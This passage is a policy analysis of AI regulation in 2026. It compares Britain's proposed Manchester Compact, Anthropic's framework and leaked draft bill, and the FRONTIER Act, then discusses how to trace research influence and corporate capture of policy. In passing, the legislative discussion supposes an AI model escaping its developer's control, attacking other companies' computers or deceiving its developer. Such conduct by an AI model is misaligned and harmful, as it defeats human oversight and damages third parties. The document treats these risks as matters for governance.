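Anthropic could deal with most of the suspicion by letting an independent panel pick the projects and guaranteeing that researchers can publish whatever they find. It could also reserve part of the money, perhaps a fifth, for questions the panel chooses without seeing Anthropic's list.

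Funding research is a slow way to reach a government, since a trial of income support may take years. Anthropic wants researchers to release early findings at agreed points because these can be more useful than a fuller answer that comes too late. That makes sense when governments would otherwise have no evidence, though politicians may keep quoting an early result after later data overturn it.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invited comments on a set of economic policy ideas and drew more than 400 responses. OpenAI closed the inbox in June while it considered whom to give grants.

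### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He announced the plan on 30 November 2026 with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office published in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have good reason to see AI as a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors.

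The first three resemble what the companies have been proposing.

| | Manchester Compact | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | People can spot problems and step in | Proof of safeguards before each new limit | No recursive self-improvement without human oversight |
| Openness | Developers share what they know and report incidents quickly | Public reports on risk tests and incidents | Regular figures on AI's share of research, oversight of AI agents, and use of computing power |
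| Outside checks | Independent experts | Tests by CAISI and independent assessors | Assessors from several organisations working inside the company |
| Limit on capability or speed | Not among the four guardrails | Yes, at a level still to be agreed | Yes, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement |

Anthropic's column draws on three sources: Kaplan's reply, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the principles for legislation by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through in turn. (Anthropic has also proposed a detailed law of its own.)

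The British government and the AI companies were looking at much of the same evidence, and could have reached similar conclusions separately. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the announcement, but the government's own AI Security Institute had also briefed him. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham was also dealing with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI had assisted.

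Burnham's guardrails differ most from OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals on whether to limit AI itself. The guardrails would let a company build a system of any capability if people could control it and outsiders could check it. Both companies want limits on how far or how fast development goes. Companies rarely ask for a stricter rule than a government has proposed, and officials should ask for details before dismissing the offer or feeling grateful for it.

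Britain's government under Burnham will seek a G20 agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan depends on the United States and China joining. If either refuses, Britain could end up with a weak agreement and no domestic law. It could lower that risk by drafting the domestic bill while the talks continue. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Company researchers who want to influence the Compact will find it easier to comment on those details than on four broad principles.

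### What officials need from a researcher

Officials who like a proposal still have to turn it into something a minister can sign. Research papers often leave out what this requires: wording for the law, a cost estimate, a body with the power to enforce the law, and a fallback in case part of the plan fails.

Suppose a researcher recommends that companies tell the US government when AI starts to speed up their research. Most papers would end with that recommendation, but the researcher could add a page like this one, in which the rule and figures are invented.

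| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Legal text | "A large developer shall notify the Center within 15 days of finding that its models' capabilities improved at least 1.5 times as fast over the past six months as over the 18 months before, using the method the Center publishes." |
| Cost | About $1.8 million a year for the government to check five companies twice a year |
| Enforcing body | CAISI, with a new power to demand records; the attorney general can seek fines |
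| Fallback | If Congress does not act, CAISI adds the same duty to its voluntary agreements with companies |

The words "using the method the Center publishes" matter because, without a fixed method, a company could choose one that kept its estimate below 1.5 and never have to notify anyone. When METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

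The cost estimate also starts from METR's work at Anthropic, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Ten such checks a year would take 275 person-weeks, or about six full-time staff working 46 weeks each. At $300,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $1.8 million a year. The estimate could easily be wrong by half, but officials can correct a rough number more easily than they can produce their own. They will also want to know what the rule would cost the companies, which a researcher inside one is better placed to estimate.

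Choosing which body should enforce a recommendation takes some knowledge of government. CAISI has the technical staff, but it works with companies through voluntary agreements, so Congress would have to give it the power to demand records. A regulator with strong legal powers might need years to hire people who understand the evidence. New York dealt with a similar problem by placing its new AI office inside an existing financial regulator.

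Bills often stall, and a voluntary agreement would at least let officials test the method and fix it before a later Congress votes. Researchers may leave out this fallback because they don't want to suggest that their first choice could fail. The rule also needs a default for disputes. If the company calculates 1.4 and CAISI calculates 1.6, the higher figure should apply until somebody settles the disagreement, because otherwise the company could delay the warning by arguing about the number.

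## A proposal followed into draft law: Anthropic in 2026

Between June and December 2026, Anthropic recommended a federal law on AI safety, turned its recommendations into a draft bill, and then admitted that some of the bill's text was wrong. Anthropic published the recommendations and somebody leaked the draft, so anyone can compare what the company told the public with what it gave Congress.

### The essay and the framework

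On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a stricter law in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He explained that Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the worst risks would take, so a detailed law could have missed them while giving companies pointless work. Anthropic had supported laws that made developers disclose their tests and incidents, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, hoping that the evidence would lead to better rules later.

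By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules, and he cited the threat that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview posed to computer security. He compared AI models to aircraft and argued that they should go through technical testing and auditing, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fell short of high safety standards.

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework the same day (Quartz, 2026). The framework would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to manage four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

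Anthropic (2026) proposed that each company publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a risk report at least every six months, and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. Each company would also have to engage an independent evaluator to review its unredacted risk report and publish the review. Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator. To counter this, it suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies in high-stakes cases. It also suggested exploring a licensing system.

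Anthropic was less definite about how to stop a dangerous model, and offered legislators several options. An agency could act if a company had skipped a required report, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the company's safeguards. The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to release more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators who feared abuse of this power could require the agency to go to court each time.

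Anthropic said Congress should preempt state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and even then only for functions that Congress "has expressly chosen to occupy". ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets the same condition in almost the same words. ARI is an advocacy group that wants strict federal rules, so the company and some of its likely critics agreed here.

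Anthropic also had its own reasons to publish then. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk and preparing to sell shares to the public while Congress negotiated over preemption.

### From the framework to a bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July with two more members from each party. They had developed it as part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). ARI responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

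The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines two main tiers of developer. Both cover only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure. A "large" developer must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years and taken in more than $50 million. It has to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, also faces assessment by a government-licensed evaluator.

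Meanwhile, Anthropic was writing its own draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said federal policymakers had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill. His team shared a draft with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was surprised that the company would offer such a text as late as September.

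Politico published the draft on Friday 16 October. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson defending its contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

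Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

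Evaluators would register with Commerce and check the companies' models. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce. The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

### The three texts compared

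*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. The table adds Anthropic's June framework, and the last column shows what changed between the framework and the draft.

| Subject | Framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Framework to draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | "Significant" death, injury or damage, in line with California's definition | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Same figures, as a condition for blocking a model | Narrowed |
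| When the government may block a model | After a finding of significant risk, or if the company skips required evaluations | More readily than under the draft, in Hashim's judgement | Only if the risk is imminent | Narrowed |
| Role of the courts | One option among several | Not central to the dispute | Commerce must prove its case; the court owes no deference to Commerce or the evaluators | One option became the rule |
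| Who may evaluate | Qualified evaluators, with published standards and perhaps licences | Licensed evaluators for very large developers | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | Lost: standards, ratings, random assignment |
| Urgent reports | Companies report incidents within 15 days | Companies report incidents | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Added |
| Security | A full programme against outsiders and insiders | Companies describe how they protect model weights | More thorough than FRONTIER, in Hashim's judgement | Largely kept |
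| Automated AI research | One of four named risks | Not a named risk | Has provisions on it, but it is not a ground for blocking | Narrowed |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of who is covered; agency can issue rules | Regulations within 180 days, with yearly review | Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Lost |
| Preemption | Only under a strong federal law, and narrowly | Overrides state laws on advanced AI | Also stops states from suspending a model | Widened |

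Several headlines about the leak led with the 50 deaths and the $1 billion, but the FRONTIER Act uses these figures too, and both sets come from California. California uses its figures to define which risks a company must plan for and report on, and it has no general power to block a model. Anthropic's draft used the same figures to determine when the government could act. That threshold may be far too high for an emergency power, even if it works well for planning and reporting.

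The word "imminent" probably weakened the proposal more than the figures did. In the framework, Anthropic had mentioned imminent risks only as a reason to let the government move faster, for example with a temporary order that would lapse if a court did not uphold it. Under the draft, the government could not block anything unless the risk was imminent.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model already on sale could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone trying. Under the framework's broadest option, the agency could act on that finding alone. Under the draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge that mass casualties were imminent, and the company could reply that there was no sign of an attack. The judge might still side with Commerce, since someone could try at any time, but the model would stay on sale during the case.

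The draft also departed from Amodei's comparison with aircraft. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before selling a new design, whereas under the draft the regulator would have had to persuade a court that a model was dangerous.

### The case against the draft

Critics focused on the evaluators, the courts and the states. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators without licences or standards would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned about such evaluator shopping in June. It had also proposed remedies, but the bill it then circulated did not include them.

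Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noticed that it required the court to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge might well consider that harm anyway, because American courts usually weigh the public interest before granting such an order. But the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had left it out on purpose.

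Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a model, mainly because of its clause on the states. If Congress stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model and also set a very demanding test for the federal government, it would replace some existing ways to stop a dangerous model with one that might rarely work.

The draft would also have been hard to fix, because only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim called that indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might fully automate its own development next year. Nat Purser of AVERI similarly argued that a federal law that overrides many state laws should at least be able to change over time.

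Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought Anthropic was protecting itself from the executive branch. The company had some reason to worry, given its dispute with the Pentagon, and an official who can switch off a company's main product could misuse that power. Anthropic's framework had also listed safeguards against such misuse, but they were meant to balance a strong power to block models. The draft kept the safeguards but dropped most of that power.

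### Where the draft was better

Hashim thought the draft meaningfully improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. The rules on automated research matter most for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, because the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and escape from human control. A company could automate its whole research department without meeting that definition.

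Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that the official in charge may raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. Anthropic expected in June that dangerous models would need less computing power over time. If they do, a threshold that can only rise would miss more and more of them.

The Act is stricter than the framework on incidents, though. It counts any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, whereas Anthropic's framework counted loss of control only if somebody died or was hurt. Under the framework, an escaped model that attacked another company's computers without hurting anyone would have counted only on some other ground, such as deceiving its developer.

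Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described the draft as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. That is a fair way to judge a bill with preemption, since useful new security rules do not help much if the bill also takes away the states' power to act on everything else.

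### How Anthropic replied

Cimino answered by 19 October, three days after the leak. He conceded most on preemption. The wording was "not precise enough", he wrote, and Anthropic would revise it to match the framework. He said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. The draft included preemption, he explained, because some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that does not limit regulation somewhere.

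He conceded less on blocking. The aim was for a court to act quickly in an emergency, as it can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and he agreed that the standard of proof could not be so high that nobody ever used the power to halt a model. But he defended a "meaningful standard" because that power is substantial. He added that the draft left the government's national security powers and export controls in place. He said it was probably time to look at the harm figures again.

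Mowshowitz replied that the workplace comparison works against Anthropic. Under American workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order against an imminent danger without notifying the employer first. He wanted the government to act in the same order with AI, taking the model down first and arguing about it afterwards. He said it had already done this informally with Anthropic's Fable 5, doing some damage to America's relations with its allies, so he thought a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge would be better for both sides.

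Amodei first responded later in October, in a long public reply to Calvin. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better and took responsibility for it. But he listed safety measures that had cost the company money, and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

Amodei gave a fuller explanation on Monday 7 December, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported. He said some congressional offices had asked for language that reflected Anthropic's approach, but the team went beyond its task by producing a complete document, and its wording on preemption was too broad. He described the document as less than a formal bill and said he had not read it. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join the company's state and federal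 lobbying in person.

The two accounts differ in emphasis. In October Cimino described the draft as a reasonable translation of the framework, though one that needed some corrections. In December Amodei said the team should not have written a full bill. Neither account is flattering, because the draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, the three state laws that Amodei had credited Anthropic with supporting in June.

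### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, has called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step.

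Anthropic has meanwhile moved on to a more ambitious plan. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law covering five things: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. The proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

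Cimino had said in October that some of the ideas about pace were so new that his team was still working out whether they could become legislative language. If they can, Anthropic will again have to translate ideas into draft law, and the work will be harder because "full recursive self-improvement", unlike "imminent", has no history in American law.

### Who should check the legal text

Someone who worked on the recommendations should compare them with the bill, clause by clause, before the company sends it out. A researcher who knew the framework could have noticed within an hour that the bill lacked the remedies for evaluator shopping. At Anthropic, the policy staff and the institute's researchers work in separate teams, so a manager would have to require this check.

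The argument for such a check rests on this case alone, and the case is ambiguous. The drafters may have overlooked the differences, or they may have deliberately weakened the text to win votes. Amodei's admission that the preemption wording was too broad suggests a mistake there, but Cimino defended the principle behind the court's role, which suggests a choice. A check can prevent mistakes, but it can't stop a deliberate concession, only require someone to take responsibility for it.

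The checker should therefore list every clause that is weaker than the published recommendation, with the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it. For Anthropic's draft, this list would have fitted on two pages, so Amodei could have read it even though a chief executive can't read every document the company sends to Congress. This advice also comes only from the Anthropic case.

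Anthropic's framework is more evidence that researchers should avoid leaving the hardest choice open. It listed several ways to block a model, and the drafters could pick the most cautious ones while staying close to its wording. Shevlane and colleagues similarly left companies to decide what counted as "sufficiently concerning". A researcher who thinks several options are acceptable can still rank them and say which combinations would be too weak.

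A company should also expect legislators to weaken whatever it proposes, as they did with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A draft that is weaker than a bill already before Congress gives opponents of regulation an easy place to start bargaining. Before circulating its text, Anthropic could have checked each clause against the FRONTIER Act, which had been public since July.

Preemption needs particular care because it is a conditional concession. Under the framework, states would lose some of their powers only if the federal law was strong enough. The draft included the concession, but the strong federal law still had to be negotiated. A drafter could link the two by writing that no state law is preempted until the federal licensing system is running. Only this case shows what happens when the condition is left out, though OpenAI's blueprint has a similar condition and will face the same risk if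 anyone turns it into a bill.

Companies could also publish their drafts. Outside lawyers found the main faults in Anthropic's text over a weekend, and the company promised corrections by Monday. Open drafting has also worked on a larger scale, for the EU's code of practice. Congressional offices may prefer to discuss early text in private, where they can consider an unpopular idea without defending it. But private drafts can leak, and readers will then compare them with everything the company has said in public.

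## Judging whether the research made a difference

Anthropic turned its policy framework into a draft bill within months, and critics doubted that the bill would be better than no law. The company could still count the bill as a success for the framework, since lobbyists used the recommendations and congressional offices read the bill. To judge a governance research team fairly, a board or funder needs to assess separately what the team produced, what happened because of that work, and whether the public benefited.

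| | Meaning | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The team finished a paper, memo or draft rule | The documents and their dates | The team, or anyone if the work is public |
| Uptake | Somebody used the work | Meeting notes, citations, copied wording, a reply to the memo | The executives or officials who received it |
| Influence | A decision came out differently because of it | Earlier and later drafts, and testimony that helps to exclude other causes | The decision-maker, and everyone else who tried to persuade them |
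| Benefit | The change was good for the public | Results, compared with what would have happened otherwise | Regulators, independent researchers and the people affected, often years later |

In the invented example about letting a new model run experiments overnight, the finished memo is the output. Uptake occurs if the chief scientist reads the memo and weighs its options. The memo has influence only if the chief scientist would have decided differently without it. It brings a benefit only if blocking access to the training code prevents more harm than it causes by slowing the research.

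Managers may reward researchers for producing a lot because output is the easiest thing to count, and they can easily miss a researcher who prevents a bad decision. If someone persuades an executive to keep a release rule that other staff wanted to weaken, the text of the rule stays the same, so an outsider can't see the researcher's effect by reading it. Only the company's internal messages would show that anybody had argued about the rule.

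### Tracing a decision

Political scientists use process tracing to explain a single decision. The investigator first states the decision precisely, such as "the clause requiring incident reports within 15 days" rather than "the law". The investigator then lists every plausible cause, which might include a company's paper, an advocacy group's campaign, an older statute and a scandal shortly before the vote. For each one, the investigator writes down which documents and testimony ought to exist if it was the real cause, then looks for them.

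Dates can rule out research as the source of a policy clause. If a draft from March already contains the clause and the company's researchers first wrote or spoke about the idea in April, their work did not produce it. Research that came before the draft proves little by itself, though, because officials receive many papers they never open. An email in which the drafter pastes a paragraph from the paper would be close to proof, but not finding one would mean little, since people also talk on the phone.

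Dated public records help in judging whether research made a difference. Agencies often publish the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies how such comments bring evidence to regulators.

Witnesses need more care because company staff may claim credit for a popular law and deny any part in an unpopular one, while officials may prefer to say they reached their own conclusions. Testimony is more convincing when it is awkward for the witness. For example, Mowshowitz records that Anthony Cimino of Anthropic confirmed that the leaked bill was "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". Cimino did so while critics were attacking the bill, when it would have been easier to disown it.

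An investigator can also put numbers on this reasoning. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe a real law.

Suppose the investigator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's paper shaped a legal clause, then finds that the clause matches the paper's wording. A match is 60% likely if the paper shaped the clause and 10% likely if it did not.

Now imagine 100 such clauses. The paper shaped 30 of them, and 18 of those match its wording. It did not shape the other 70, but 7 of those match anyway. The paper therefore shaped 18 of the 25 matching clauses:

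(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

Next, the investigator finds the same phrase in an older document, perhaps another company's safety framework, which both the researcher and the official had probably read. The official could have copied the phrase from there, so the chance of a match without the paper's influence is much higher than 10%. If it is 40%, 28 of the 70 clauses would match, and the chance that the paper mattered falls to 18 / (18 + 28), or 39%. If the older document made a match equally likely whether or not the paper mattered, the wording would not be evidence, and the figure would return to 30%.

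A detail that appears only in the paper can make the case strong again. For example, the paper might misstate a number from the older document, and the clause might repeat the mistake. Among clauses with matching wording, this might happen 20% of the time if the official used the paper and 1% of the time by coincidence. The repeated mistake then raises the chance that the official used the paper to 93%. If the mistake is missing from the clause, the chance drops only to 34%, because an official who used the paper could easily have corrected it.

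| Evidence so far (illustrative) | Chance that the paper shaped the clause |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Matching wording | 72% |
| Matching wording, and an older document with the same phrase | 39% |
| The same, and the clause repeats the paper's mistake | 93% |
| The same, but the clause does not repeat the mistake | 34% |

The result also depends on the starting figure. A sceptic who began at 10% would reach only 40% after seeing the matching wording, assuming no older document had been found. Investigators should therefore publish their starting figure so that readers can substitute their own.

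### Two companies and one law

In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic "played a key role" in California's SB 53. Curi credits OpenAI with influencing the same law. Both claims could be true, but neither comes with supporting documents.

If a clause in the bill resembled Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that would prove little about where the clause came from. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalize practices that it and "many other frontier AI companies already follow". It had earlier made a similar comment about the draft report by California's expert group, and the final report shaped the bill. The clause could therefore have come from Anthropic's staff, from the experts or from another company's framework. The experts may also have borrowed from Anthropic's policy, in which case the policy's drafters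 would have influenced the law without speaking to a legislator.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was "not the limiting factor" in how strong the law turned out, a claim that would be easier to check. If the company asked legislators in writing to keep the annual audits they later removed, it could publish the letter, and the senator's office could confirm the date it arrived.

Even if research is shown to have played a role in passing a law, people can still dispute whether the law was a benefit. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic publicly opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. SB 53 is probably better than no law, but it is a retreat from SB 1047. However, the governor vetoed SB 1047, so comparing the two bills is fair only if more support from companies could have changed his mind.

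### Research on corporate influence

Researchers who study corporate influence face the same problem on a larger scale, because most of the evidence is private. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by interviewing AI policy experts anonymously. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, one of them with a group. The interviewees, most of them American, came from government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI.

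| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards certain problems, or offer their own practices as the default rules |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university research or supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their systems and publicise flattering examples |
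| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers, or want to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the press, which then influences officials |

These counts show which channels the experts thought important, not how well each one works. The interviewer also showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking about them, which may have prompted some answers.

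Wei and colleagues count influence as regulatory capture only if the resulting policy goes against the public interest, so lobbying alone does not establish it. Most interviewees did not think American policy had been captured, though many worried about how much influence companies already had. They mainly feared weak regulation or none at all, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

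The experts also disagreed about what the public interest is. They named 14 goals for regulation, but only preventing harm came up in most interviews. Two experts could therefore agree that a company's paper had changed a law but disagree about whether the change served the public interest.

Agenda-setting, the channel the experts named most often, is close to a governance researcher's job. One think-tank executive thought that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often do good. A governance team accused of capture therefore has to show that officials also heard about the options the company disliked, rather than deny that it sets agendas.

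*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, takes a much harsher view. The researchers searched news coverage of major international AI events for signs of capture and found 249 instances. Most often, companies were shaping how people talk and think about AI, or breaking or contesting laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The most common justifications included the claims that regulation stifles innovation and that the national interest is at stake. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers sorted the methods into 27 established patterns and likened them to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

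Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. Their count shows that the tactics are common, but it does not measure how often they worked. For example, a company that breaks copyright law may deserve punishment even if it has not influenced any regulator. News coverage also misses private meetings, so the study may undercount the tactics that matter most.

Companies also spend heavily on politics. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. Anthropic (2026) has since given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, in two equal donations in February and July. The group may use the money for public education and policy work, but not to influence the election of any candidate. The same sum would pay 30 institute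 analysts for about four and a half years at $295,000 a year, the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for the role.

OpenAI added three people to its state policy work in September 2026, including former policy staff from Amazon and Meta, according to Curi. If a company's researchers and lobbyists push for a law that its donations also support, its governance team should be cautious about claiming credit for it.

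### Why regulators still listen

Regulators cannot avoid the problem by refusing to hear from companies, because companies know things nobody else does. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies are doing.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accepts that policymakers look for expertise where they can find it, but warns that the large technology companies supplying it have interests of their own. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. At a hearing, the staffer said, these former officials gave legislators "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company.

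Other groups besides AI companies also stand to gain from influencing AI rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It predicts that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, health care businesses and media companies. Those groups would still lobby an official who shut out only the AI companies.

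Officials can at least distinguish the claims a company lets others check from those it asks them to take on trust. If a researcher says a proposed test is impractical, an official could ask for the results of a trial and let an independent assessor repeat it.

### Anthropic's account of its own benefits

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first in what the company says will be an annual series on its progress towards its charter. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, writes that she would not expect anyone to take that progress on faith. She promises "concrete proof", and her examples are specific enough to test.

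| Claim | What an outsider could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The World Health Organization's Africa office produces its Ebola situation report in under an hour, down from as much as a day | Ask the office, and compare when the reports came out | Whether faster reports improved the response |
| Clinic dashboards in Burkina Faso flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases | Ask the International Rescue Committee, whose team requested them | Whether staff would have noticed the spike anyway, and whether patients got better care |
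| Defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws before attackers could exploit them | Ask software maintainers, and count the flaws they have made public | Whether attackers already knew of some |
| Claude designed new protein binders, an early step in making drugs | Make the proteins in another laboratory, if Anthropic shares the designs | Whether any of them leads to a medicine |
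| Anthropic asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they want from AI | Read the questions and totals, if Anthropic publishes them | Whether the people who answered resemble other users |

The first three are good claims because each points to someone outside Anthropic who can confirm or deny it. They are strong evidence of uptake but weaker evidence of benefit.

None of them covers governance research, however, since they all concern what people did with Claude or want from AI. The closest part of the report's structure is the second of its five "pillars", the goals against which Anthropic measures itself. Anthropic defines this goal as developers everywhere following safe practices, "sustained by industry norms and enforced by regulation". Anyone can check progress by reading the laws. In December 2026 the goal was still a long way off, since Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act and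 California let a company rewrite its own framework. If the goal is ever met, an investigator would still have to work out how much Anthropic contributed.

The other four goals are solving the technical problems of AI safety, strengthening democracy and global stability, expanding prosperity, and sharing the benefits with everyone. All of them depend on many other people, so they could fail despite a company's excellent work or succeed with very little help from it.

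Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' financial interests with the benefit to the public. Unlike American nonprofits, it does not have to file yearly public documents with the tax authorities, as the software developer Willison (2026) notes. However, Willison links to copies of its founding documents, which a researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, obtained from the state of Delaware. They show that the company changed its stated purpose from developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" in 2021 to developing it for humanity's long-term benefit now. Both versions are too broad for an outsider to say that the company has failed to achieve its purpose.

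Selling shares to the public will add pressure for profit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market filing leaves it some "wiggle room" on that promise.

The report ends with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees know Anthropic well, but they are part of its governance, so their opinion cannot replace an outside audit.

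Outside critics have been much harsher. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had signed the "MisAnthropic Statement" along with scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the same self-improving AI that it warns about. The accusation concerns the company's strategy, and someone could accept it and still believe every claim in the table.

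In October, Dario Amodei listed costly safety measures that, according to Mowshowitz, include delaying a model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. These costs are a good reason to think the company means what it says, but they are weaker evidence that the measures help, since a company can sincerely spend money on the wrong things.

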